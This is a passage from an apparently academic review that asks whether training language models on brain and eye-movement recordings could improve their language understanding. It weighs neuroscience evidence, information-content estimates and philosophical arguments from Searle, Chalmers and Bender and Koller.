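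Early layers matched early brain responses and deeper layers matched later ones, with a correlation of 0.99 averaged over models. This figure is less striking than it looks, because nine points that rise together easily give a high correlation. But untrained models did not show the order, and it became clearer as models grew. In a family of eight models that differ only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44 at 14 million parameters, which was not statistically significant, to 0.96 at 12 billion. Context had a similar effect. For Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation was 0.19 without any preceding words and 0.93 with a thousand. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* describes a similar correspondence between layers and timing in Broca's area, a language region at the front of the brain.

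The gains levelled off here too. Most of the benefit of context came within 50 words, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did little better than the one with 3 billion. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, found the same with fMRI recordings of people listening to Moth Radio Hour stories. In one family of models, the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions had practically identical brain scores, and the 1.5-billion version scored 0.07 lower.

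They then compressed the models by storing their parameters less precisely or by deleting the smallest ones. Compression damaged the models' handling of grammar, word forms and the links between sentences, but with most methods the brain scores hardly changed. With only 3,737 images for fitting, small differences may have gone undetected.

This is useful evidence for the text-only view. If a damaged model and an intact one get the same brain score, training a model to raise its score may not restore what the damaged one lost. But Merlin and Toneva report that deliberately removing a model's match with the brain harms its linguistic competence.

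### How much information a recording holds

Recordings might still teach a model something if they contained enough that text lacks. It is possible to estimate roughly how much they contain. Think of a measured response as the sum of a noise-free response, which the brain would give to the same text every time, and noise. Suppose that both follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and that the measured response correlates at r with the noise-free one. Then one measurement carries

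−½ log₂(1 − r²) bits

of information about the noise-free response. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Schrimpf and colleagues estimated ceilings of 0.17 to 0.32, which suggests that r = 0.3 is a reasonable and perhaps generous value. The podcast recordings provide a second check. Antonello and colleagues calculate the highest possible correlation with the average of N listenings as 1/√(1 + q/N), where q is the ratio of noise to signal. In their best voxel, the correlation with the average of ten listenings was 0.82. That gives q ≈ 4.9, so the limit for a single listening would be about 1/√5.9 ≈ 0.41. Many voxels are much noisier than that.

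With r = 0.3, the formula gives 0.068 bits per measurement, so it takes about 15 images to learn one bit from one component of the signal. Neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, so an image contains fewer separate measurements than voxels. If there are 100 independent components, each image carries 6.8 bits, and the 4,028 images in a Moth Radio Hour recording carry about 27,000 bits, or 3.4 kilobytes. At 30,000 voxels per image and two bytes per value, the raw file takes up about 240 megabytes, nearly all of it noise or repetition.

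| Recording, one person | Images | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moth Radio Hour | 4,028 | 1.5 kB | 3.4 kB | 10 kB |
| Larger Moth set | 11,543 | 4.2 kB | 9.8 kB | 30 kB |
| English podcasts | 33,000 | 12 kB | 28 kB | 86 kB |

These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The number of components is an assumption, and 1,000 components would make every figure ten times larger. The figures are also too high because the calculation treats each image as new evidence, although the slow blood response spreads over several images. Real signals are also not exactly Gaussian.

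The comparison with text holds despite all of these doubts. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, puts Tolstoy's *War and Peace* at about 3 megabytes, roughly 900 times the 3.4 kilobytes. The OPT models trained on 180 billion tokens and the first LLaMA models on 1.4 trillion, far more text than one novel. Even if each token contained only one bit of information that the model could not have predicted, OPT's training text would supply more than six million times as much information as the recording.

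The recording covers about 134 minutes of stories, or around 23,000 words at the speaking rate of Goldstein's podcast, so the 27,000 bits come to about 1.2 per word. Some of that information reflects the sound of the voice, and a model can already infer some of it from the words themselves.

However, current methods don't extract all the information in brain recordings. *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?* (2024) estimates that, in programs that reconstruct what a person heard from fMRI, a perfect encoding model would recover 2.7 more bits than the best existing one, on a measure described in the paper as conservative.

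Rothschild's explanation of why text teaches so well also applies to brain recordings. People who describe a situation leave out most of the detail and keep what matters to them. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video is about 2.5 megabytes, nearly as much as *War and Peace*, and a system that learns from video has to discover which parts are important. A system that learns from brain recordings has the same problem, and the recordings are also very noisy.

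### What the leading models learned from

Developers of commercial models keep many details secret, but Rothschild notes that the core method, training a very large network to predict the next token of text, is public. Lupyan and colleagues add that a relatively small amount of supervised training follows, in which the model sees examples of tasks such as summarising a document. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) also mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and connecting the model to outside programs. None of these accounts includes brain recordings in the training.

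Mahowald and colleagues concluded in 2024 that learning to predict the next word had brought models close to human level in the rules and patterns of English. They found the models less consistent at reasoning and at using language in the world. In 2025, Rothschild still listed mathematics and long arguments among the models' weaknesses. Both accounts of the models' weaknesses are now out of date, since the leading models of late 2026 are strong in mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning. Lupyan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was already impossible to tell reliably whether a person or a leading model had written a given text. They also point out that models learned from text some of the abilities that psychologists had thought necessary for learning language, such as inferring what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

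"Text is enough" is a loose description, because human ratings and worked examples also contributed to the models' progress. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that models got this far without data from anyone's brain. Secrecy about training leaves a little doubt about that claim. Meta and Google both have researchers who work with brain recordings, and some of them co-wrote studies described above. Those studies used the recordings to compare models with people, and the models tested had learned from text.

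The success of these models shows that brain recordings are unnecessary for high language ability. The recordings could still be useful, since a model that also trained on them might have reached the same level sooner or with less text.

### Replies on behalf of the recordings

Defenders of training on human signals can object that the value of information does not depend on its quantity. A preference label, which records which of two answers a person liked better, carries at most one bit, so the 27,000 bits in the Moth recording are at least as much information as 27,000 preference labels. Developers use such labels to change how chatbots behave. The size of the recordings therefore cannot settle whether training on them helps.

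The comparison with preference labels has two weaknesses. First, a label marks which answer is better, which is exactly what the developer wants to change, whereas most of the variation in an fMRI signal has no known connection with any language skill. Second, labels depend on what the model has already learned from text. Lupyan and colleagues stress that supervised training is effective only on a sufficiently large base model. A small signal can make a model favour something it can already do, but it cannot supply a vocabulary or a body of facts. So this reply supports the hope of Hollenstein, Renggli and colleagues that EEG might provide a useful bias, but it gives much less support to Agrawal's claim that recordings contain knowledge that models lack.

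Another reply is that people learn language from far fewer words than models do. Hosseini and colleagues cite estimates that children encounter between 9 and 110 million words by age ten, and note that some models receive the equivalent of 20,000 years of human exposure. Something about people must account for the difference, perhaps the structure of the brain at birth, or the fact that children see, touch and talk to the things and people that words describe. Brain and eye-movement recordings of adults don't obviously contain either. The result from Hosseini and colleagues doesn't remove the difference, because it concerns brain scores, and models' scores on some language tests keep improving well beyond 100 million words.

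The efficiency of human learners matters most where training data are scarce, and speech models are the best example. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) uses models that had learned from 960 hours of audio, together with up to 16 hours of fMRI recordings per listener. That is a ratio of about 60 to one, compared with millions to one for text models. The argument from quantity is therefore much weaker for speech models, where researchers have also reported gains from brain-tuning.

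A third reply is based on the brain activity that models predict poorly. GPT2-xl reached only 32 per cent of the ceiling on stories, and Schrimpf and colleagues suggest this may be because the models lack real meaning and focus on nearby words. In the podcast recordings, models still did a poor job of explaining activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex and the angular gyrus, a region associated with high-level meaning. If the brain is doing something there that models don't do, they might learn it from recordings.

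Some of the brain response that text models don't explain has nothing to do with understanding. When Antonello and colleagues added representations from a speech model, predictions improved mostly in the auditory cortex, which suggests that the text model lacked information about sound. Scores also rise steeply with longer recordings, so low scores partly reflect a shortage of data for fitting the regression.

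*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) describes a more direct test. The researchers suspected that GPT-2 XL predicted some MEG responses badly because it had too little knowledge of social and emotional life and of the physical world. They fine-tuned it on datasets about each of these subjects, without brain recordings. The fine-tuned models then predicted MEG responses better than the original while the brain was processing the words. The researchers had used brain recordings to identify what the model lacked, but they supplied some of it with text alone.

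## The view that understanding needs more than the brain's language areas

GPT-2 XL's weakness in social, emotional and physical knowledge fits another rival view of training on human signals. Supporters of this view, many of them cognitive neuroscientists, think the brain's language network handles only part of understanding. If so, a recording from that network shows how a person processed a sentence, but little of what the person understood it to mean.

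### Shallow and deep understanding

*What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) discusses the sentence "The man transfers the wet glue from one piece of wood to another". One reader recognises the words, works out who does what to what, and goes on to the next sentence. Another wonders how the man moved the glue, and pictures a knife scraping it off or the two pieces pressed together.

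Casto and colleagues call the quick reading shallow understanding. It produces a representation that draws only on knowledge of how people use words. Deep understanding means building a mental model of the people, objects and places in the text, which psychologists call a situation model, and connecting it to knowledge of the world. Shallow understanding is often good enough, but it can miss that a sentence like "More people have been to Russia than I have" makes no sense, because the sentence sounds fine at first.

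Casto and colleagues' exportation hypothesis is that shallow and deep understanding happen in different parts of the brain. The language network builds a shallow representation. Deep understanding requires the network to export this representation to regions that model minds, objects and places, or that handle perception and movement. Those regions also respond to pictures, films and real events, so the researchers don't count them as language areas. Nobody knows yet whether the language network sends its output only to the relevant region or to all of them at once.

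The hypothesis builds on a distinction that three of its four proponents had drawn with Mahowald and colleagues. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns, including what words mean and how their meanings combine. Functional competence is the ability to use language in real situations, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and social understanding. A model with only formal competence might accept "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" as good English, but fail to conclude that the semantics has improved when the prompt states that the syntax has.

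### The evidence from the brain

The language network does not respond reliably when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. It also seems to work on short stretches of text, up to about a sentence.

Casto and colleagues' main evidence that the language network's representations are shallow is an fMRI comparison. The network responded as strongly to well-formed nonsense such as "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to "Sally went to the park to walk her dog". They conclude that knowledge of the world does not constrain what the network computes. This may be right, but two sentences can produce equally strong responses with different patterns across voxels. Encoding models and brain-tuning use these patterns, so the recordings could still give them information about plausibility.

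Separate evidence from brain damage indicates that much of what people know and think does not depend on the language network. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, yet some can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. Conversely, people with semantic dementia can still speak but struggle to match a pumpkin with its usual colour, even when they see only pictures.

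McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2019) interpret the patient evidence differently in *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*. They tentatively suggest that the brain represents language and relations together, citing patients with damage to frontal and parietal language areas who have profound trouble reasoning about relations. The damage may also have reached nearby frontal and parietal areas that handle reasoning, which would reconcile the two accounts, but the question remains open.

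The best evidence for exportation comes from the right temporo-parietal junction, part of a network that people use to think about other minds. Suppose a story has Anna leave her keys in a drawer, and Ben move them to a shelf while she is out. To predict where Anna will look, a reader has to track what she believes. The region responds strongly to such stories, and much less to logically similar ones about a physical record, such as an out-of-date photograph. It responds even when people read without being asked a question, and it also responds to silent films that involve characters' thoughts.

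For other systems the evidence is much thinner:

| What the system models | Evidence that language engages it |
|---|---|
| Other minds | Strong: responds during ordinary reading, and to silent films |
| Physical objects and events | Responds more to verbal problems about physical situations than about social ones |
| Places and routes | Preliminary: responds to paragraphs about places and navigation |
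| Movement | Reading "lick", "pick" or "kick" activated areas in or near those for moving the mouth, arm or leg, but later results depend on task and context |
| Faces and visual motion | Responds when people deliberately imagine them; unknown for faces in ordinary reading, and one study of motion found no response |

Casto and colleagues set three criteria for stronger evidence that a brain region contributes to understanding. The region should have a specific, known function, because activity in an area that serves many purposes is hard to interpret. Researchers should locate it separately in each person with a standard test, since its position varies and averaging across people blurs it with neighbouring regions. Finally, language should raise its activity above the resting level. A region that only falls less below that level for some topics than for others is unlikely to be essential,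 although they do not rule it out.

Much of the earlier research fails these criteria, and the four scientists acknowledge other weaknesses in the hypothesis. They consider activity outside the language network necessary for deep understanding but not sufficient, because a person can try to build a mental model of a confusing description and fail. There is also no agreed behavioural test of how deeply someone has understood a text. Without one, it is hard to see how an experiment could refute the hypothesis by showing that a person understood deeply without exportation.

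### A model organised like the brain

Agrawal's thesis cites McClelland and colleagues in support of combining neuroscience with AI to give models "some comprehension capability". Their paper argues for combining the two fields but does not propose training a model on eye movements or brain recordings.

McClelland and colleagues use eye-movement recordings as evidence of how people understand language. In one experiment they describe, people looked at a scene while listening to a sentence. On hearing "The man will drink", they looked at a full wine glass, and on hearing "The man drank", they looked at an empty beer glass. In another experiment, people heard that two frogs were beside a log and a fish swam under it, and they later noticed if "it" had been changed to "them". If the frogs had been on the log, the fish swam under both the log and the frogs with either wording, and people accepted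 the changed sentence as the one they had heard because they had remembered the situation and not the words.

McClelland and colleagues conclude that AI developers should copy the way the brain organises understanding. They sketch a model that receives pictures paired with descriptions, grouped into episodes and stories. One part handles words and another handles objects, and each learns to restore missing pieces of its own input with help from the other. A third part keeps a compressed record of the current episode, and a separate memory, modelled on the hippocampus and surrounding areas, stores each state. With this memory, a model given the word "numbat" once, beside a picture, could retrieve the name when next shown the animal.

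They also want models to act. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained a program to follow instructions in a virtual room. It learned to lift 20 objects but to put only ten of them in particular places. When told to place the other ten, it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. A program that received only single still images generalised significantly worse.

The models in these proposals would learn from pictures, text and the results of actions. Developers have since taken similar approaches. Casto and colleagues list language models connected to vision models, logic provers, physics engines and better memory systems.

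### Perception, action and other people

The demand for pictures and action is part of a wider argument about grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to. In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) argue that nobody can learn language from the radio, from television or alone. They arrange the sources a learner might use in five levels, each adding something the one below it cannot supply: a small collection of text, the whole internet, perception, physical action, and social life.

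They ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A program trained on internet text may know that oranges and baseballs both roll. One that has seen them may also know how much each gives when squeezed, but misjudge how much force people use on them. A program that has handled all three objects knows that an orange and a baseball feel similar in the hand, while an orange and a banana both have a peel and can be eaten. The social level matters because words affect people. Someone who sees "BULL" painted on a fence has to infer that another person put it there as a warning.

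Part of their case is out of date, including the pronoun puzzles that they could still cite against text models in 2020. Text-trained models have also learned a good deal about the physical world. The six language models that Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* averaged 81 per cent on questions about topics such as buoyancy, elasticity and temperature. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues more broadly that networks trained only on text can be plausible models of how people understand language, despite the objection about grounding.

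Bisk and colleagues make a stronger argument from what people leave unwritten. Writers assume that readers see and hear the same world, so they rarely mention what is obvious to everyone. Text is therefore a biased sample of what people know, and more text of the same kind does not remove the bias. How much this still limits the best models is an empirical question.

Agrawal also cites Dubova's *Building Human-Like Communicative Intelligence: A Grounded Perspective* (2022) for the claim that transformers don't understand language. But if grounding is what they lack, they need contact with the world, and recordings of people reading sentences on a screen would provide that only very indirectly.

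### What the recordings could then teach

The exportation hypothesis implies a limit on brain-tuning. Training can pass on only what varies in the recordings, so if the language network represents only how words combine, a model tuned on recordings from it can learn shallow understanding at most.

Text already teaches models most of that. Mahowald and colleagues mention a model trained on roughly as much language as a child might meet. On a broad test, it chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 86 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for people. GPT2-xl already came close to the noise ceiling when predicting brain responses to sentences and short passages, so recordings of this sort leave little measurable room for improvement. Brain scores also seem to follow formal competence more closely than functional competence.

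However, Casto and colleagues think that information probably flows both ways between the language network and other brain areas, since world knowledge, gestures and the visible surroundings all affect how people process a sentence. Recordings from the language network may therefore contain traces of deeper processing elsewhere. Many fMRI datasets, including the Harry Potter set, cover the whole brain, so the objection is strongest where researchers keep only the voxels in the language network. It applies less clearly to EEG, which mixes signals from many areas, and to eye movements, which depend on everything that makes a reader pause.

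Casto and colleagues expect exportation to be more likely when a passage is longer than a sentence or so and when readers care about it, and less likely when readers are short of time. On that basis, the ZuCo recordings are poorly suited to capturing deep understanding, because participants read single sentences and, in one condition, only checked each sentence for a type of fact. A Harry Potter chapter or a Moth story gives people more reason to build a situation model.

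Researchers could instead train language models on recordings from the brain areas that build such models, as Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva did with a social region. Brain imaging gives some reason to try this. McClelland and colleagues report that scenes lasting tens of seconds produce largely the same patterns in certain brain areas whether people watch them in a film, hear or read a description, or recall them later. Those patterns must reflect the situation more than the wording.

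But a situation-level signal may be too coarse to teach a model much. The response in the right temporo-parietal junction indicates that a reader is thinking about someone's beliefs, and the known effects are mostly differences in strength. A model could learn from them that a passage concerns beliefs, but not whether Anna thinks her keys are in the drawer or on the shelf. An annotator could also mark such passages by hand, probably at lower cost. Finer patterns within the region might reveal more, but the studies Casto and colleagues rely on don't settle this.

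fMRI recordings of people watching films raise a different problem, because a developer who has the film can train on it directly, and it contains far more information and much less noise than measurements of the viewer's blood flow. The recordings could still help identify which parts of the film mattered to the viewer. Eye movements may be better suited to this than fMRI. In the wine-glass experiment, people's gaze showed which object they expected, whereas a long pause on a printed word shows only that something was difficult.

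Recording people who act is harder still. A person in an fMRI scanner has to lie nearly motionless, and muscle activity obscures the brain signal in EEG. Such recordings also would not let a program test its own guesses, which is the main thing Bisk and colleagues want. They think a program needs to throw things to learn whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes a better frisbee, and a recording of someone else's throw does not let it try another plate.

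### Where a text model and the brain part

*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* examines where language models differ from people. The researchers used MEG recordings of eight people reading the Harry Potter chapter and of one person listening to six Moth stories. They used an encoding model to predict the MEG signal from GPT-2 XL's representation of each word, computed with the 19 words before it. They then compared the 100 sentences with the largest prediction errors to the 100 with the smallest.

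To avoid guessing at the reasons, the researchers had GPT-3 propose descriptions of how the two groups of sentences differed, and a separate model checked each description on held-back sentences. Several of the top ten descriptions for Harry Potter concerned emotion, conflict or body language, and one concerned characters interacting with their surroundings. The researchers grouped these into two themes, social and emotional intelligence and physical commonsense. Ten people who judged pairs of sentences also tended to find that the top descriptions fitted the badly predicted sentences better.

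The themes match the exportation hypothesis well, since minds and physical objects are two of the subjects it assigns to systems outside the language network. However, the list also included complex grammar, which tied for first place and has no obvious link to either theme. The evidence from the Moth listener was weaker, since only one of the ten descriptions, about fiction or exaggeration, was statistically significant. MEG sensors pick up signals from much of the brain at once, so the study cannot show that the badly predicted activity came from outside the language network.

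The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on either about 33,000 questions about feelings and social situations or about 16,000 questions about everyday physical tasks. Fine-tuning improved predictions of the MEG signal in roughly the first 300 milliseconds after a word appeared. For at least part of that time, the gains were larger for words that raters had marked as belonging to the topic. The models predicted words in the rest of the book about as well as before, so a general improvement in language modelling does not explain the result.

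### Separate systems that emerge from text

A model might develop the brain's division of labour from text alone. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that a model would need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence, which developers could build in or which could emerge during training. They did not claim that text-trained models could never achieve functional competence.

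Han, Fedorenko and colleagues looked for the second possibility in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains, chosen to match four networks in the human brain. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Another pair changed "the key" to "the keys", so the right verb changed from "is" to "are".

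The team then estimated how much each of a model's neurons contributed to each task. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes on the way to its output. The score is

(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient,

where the gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that neuron. Suppose a neuron's value is 2.0 for 86 + 15 and 0.5 for 86 + 16, and the gradient is 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that changes just as much but has no influence on the answer scores zero, and so does an influential neuron that has the same value in both cases.

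For every task, the team took the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. A program that grouped the tasks only by shared neurons nearly recovered the four domains.

Because the scores are estimates, the team also tested the neurons' effects directly. They replaced the values of one task's top neurons with their values from the alternative problems, then measured accuracy on every other task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent on average for tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 per cent for tasks in other domains.

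| Domain | Tasks | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Arithmetic, logic and code | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Models with damaged language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before. Damaging the physical-reasoning neurons led models to wrong conclusions, stated in well-formed sentences. These patterns closely resemble aphasia and semantic dementia, although damaging the social neurons had a fairly small effect even on social reasoning.

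Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so the groups might reflect topics rather than kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 can represent the meanings of social and physical words but could not solve the reasoning tasks. It showed the split between language and everything else, but not the split among the three kinds of reasoning. The team also found that similar wording in the problems did not fully explain the pattern.

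The match with the brain is less certain than the separation inside the models. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so the assignment of tasks to brain networks is partly a hypothesis. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* used a different method and found clusters with mixed skills, not the highly localised specialisation that some brains have. These clusters partly resemble the more distributed organisation of bird and small-mammal brains.

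Casto and colleagues accept that text-only models can develop specialised systems, citing Han and colleagues as an example. Their definition of deep understanding leaves room for this, because it requires a rich mental model, which may include perceptual or motor representations. They leave open whether artificial systems need extra modules to reach it. By Bisk and colleagues' stricter definitions, a learner that can succeed without perception has not reached the third level, however its neurons are organised. A text-trained model could therefore have all four of these systems and still not have learned language in their sense.

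## The view that matching a brain is not understanding

Bisk and colleagues object to how text models learn, but the last rival view applies no matter how a model learned. Its supporters, most of them philosophers, hold that a computer program could reproduce a brain's activity exactly and still understand nothing. The classic text is John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

### The Chinese room

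Searle was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people say no, although the story never mentions this. Schank's programs could draw similar conclusions from stored information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle calls strong AI took this to mean that the programs literally understood the stories.

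Searle tests the claim by imagining that he does the computer's work himself. He knows no Chinese, and he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. When he receives Chinese symbols, he uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back, recognising them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, or that they treat the symbols he returns as answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He is doing everything the computer does, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

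Searle thinks machines can understand, because he considers the brain a machine. An artificial machine might also understand, in his view, if it had the brain's causal powers. Whether anything other than neurons has those powers is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll. He denies only that running a program is enough by itself to produce understanding, whatever hardware it runs on.

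### Copying a brain's activity

Of the replies that Searle's paper answers, the "brain simulator" reply, from Berkeley and MIT, comes closest to brain-tuning. It imagines a program that simulates every neuron firing, at every synapse, in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. According to the reply, if the program does what the speaker's brain does, it seems arbitrary to say that only the speaker understands.

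Searle finds this an odd reply for AI researchers to make, because they had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain, much as one can understand a program without knowing the hardware. He then replaces the room with a set of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, a man looks up in English which valves to turn, and after all the right "firings" the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and Searle thinks it absurd to say that the two together do. He adds that the man could in principle memorise the whole arrangement and work through the firings in his imagination.

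Searle argues that the simulator is "simulating the wrong things about the brain". It copies the order of events in the brain but not the brain's causal power to produce intentional states, meaning states that are about something. The weak point in his argument is that he does not say which physical properties give the brain this power, so it is hard to rule out that the pattern of firing is what matters.

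Searle grants his opponents a perfect copy of the brain's firing, and brain-tuning provides nothing close to one. It usually trains a model to predict fMRI images, which are a slow and blurred effect of that firing. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so each of the roughly 30,000 values in an image from the Harry Potter dataset sums up the activity of a few million. Many different sequences of firing would produce practically the same image, so a model could predict the images as well as the noise allows without reproducing any of those sequences.

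The training objective rewards only the predictions that come out of an extra output layer, so it doesn't require the model's own layers to pass information along as neurons do. Houghton, Kazanina and Sukumaran (2023), in *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism*, consider it peculiar even to suggest that language models are models of the neural dynamics behind language, because scientists know too little about those dynamics. EEG and MEG sensors also add up the activity of very many neurons, and eye movements are an even less direct measure of brain activity.

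Anyone who accepts Searle's answer to the brain simulator reply should therefore deny that brain-tuning can produce understanding. Rejecting his answer does not show that it can, because the reply's defenders rely on an exact copy of the brain, which brain-tuning does not produce.

### Two ways of disagreeing with Searle

Some of Searle's critics at Berkeley agreed that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but said that the whole system does, including the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics might say that he now contains a subsystem that understands Chinese, but Searle argued that their only evidence would be its correct answers, and whether correct answers show understanding is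 the point in dispute. He added that a stomach also processes information at some level of description, and nobody thinks it understands.

This answer is less conclusive than Searle suggests. A man might memorise rules for manipulating strings of letters and digits that, unknown to him, encode chess positions. He could then play excellent chess without knowing it, so a process he carries out can have abilities that he wouldn't recognise as his own. The example doesn't settle whether such a process could also have understanding, which was the original dispute.

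If the critics are right, understanding depends on what the whole system does and how it is organised. Training on brain and eye-movement data could help by improving either, but a model that reached the same organisation from text alone would understand just as much.

David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, makes a different argument, about conscious experience. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips until only chips remain. Each chip responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the all-silicon system has no experience, then either experience vanished suddenly when a single neuron was replaced, which would require a law of nature unlike any other, or it faded gradually.

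To show what fading would involve, Chalmers describes Joe, who is about halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe talks about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences tepid pink and murky brown. He is rational and conscious, yet wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely and concludes that experience would stay the same throughout. On Searle's water pipes, Chalmers remarks that 10¹¹ neurons do produce consciousness, though that seems just as strange.

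Chalmers presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that its scope is also limited, because the laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to have the right organisation. Applying the argument to understanding also requires assuming that understanding, like experience, depends only on how a system is organised.

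Even with that assumption, the argument doesn't support brain-tuning. Chalmers requires two systems to share their organisation in enough detail to fix all their behavioural dispositions, and he thinks the level of single neurons would probably do. He points out that at a coarse enough level, a brain is just two hemispheres that affect each other, and many things share that organisation. Brain-tuning aims for a match much closer to that coarse level than to the level of single neurons. Each of Chalmers's chips must also do what the neuron it replaces would have done in every situation, whereas a brain-tuned model only has to predict the brain's response to the text in the experiment and, if it generalises, to similar text.

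### Form and meaning

Searle's argument applies to any program. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a narrower case about models that learn only from text. They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent it can be used to convey. Understanding "Open the window!" means working out from the words what the speaker wants. A text model is trained on many examples of e and none of i, so Bender and Koller argue that it cannot learn how the two are related.

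In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on, it has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say on similar occasions. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot help. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

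Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models now often give plausible answers to questions about things like coconut catapults, and that a superintelligent octopus should do better still. Bender and Koller were wrong to expect a system trained only on form to fail practical questions. They could still maintain that A supplies all the meaning when reading the octopus's messages, however good the messages become.

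The computer scientist Mark Bishop makes a related case in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (2021). He attributes the mistakes of AI systems to computation itself, which he thinks cannot produce understanding. This puts him closer to Searle than to researchers who blame the mistakes on an inability to reason about cause and effect.

These views never became a consensus among people who build language models. In a 2022 survey described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

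### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. There is no object to point at for "justice", and people can easily think about an aphid-sized accordion, which doesn't exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps look like. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or be a barcode, and people would still call it a stamp if they paid for it and attached it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this account, the meaning of "stamp" lies mostly in its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery, and reference is an optional part of a concept's role that matters for some words and not for others.

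A model might learn such relations from text because people's concepts shaped it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one of them. Text would be a similarly narrow record of how people think.

Brain recordings could be another such record, since thought affects them too. But Piantadosi and Hill argue that nobody can tell what a system means from its training data, only from how its internal states relate to each other. Under their theory, brain-tuning would improve a model's grasp of meaning only if it moved those relations closer to people's. Moussa and colleagues' comparison of "divine" with "god" and "divide" is a small test of whether it does. The theory gives no reason to think recordings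 are necessary, and Piantadosi and Hill expect the richest improvement to come from perception and action.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that words and internal states need a connection to the world, and argue that some language models already have one. They start from a puzzle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up symbols but will find only more symbols, never the things they stand for. Language models compute with lists of numbers (vectors) instead of symbols, but they seem to face the same difficulty, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call the vector grounding problem.

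Their solution draws on two kinds of theory about how one thing represents another. According to causal theories, an internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use that information. But causal links are everywhere, and they can't explain how a representation can be wrong. Teleological theories therefore also consider the state's function, which comes from its history. The heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that did so helped their owners survive. Similarly, evolution selected certain neurons in the visual system to detect edges, so that is their function. When an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene.

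Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can meet both conditions:

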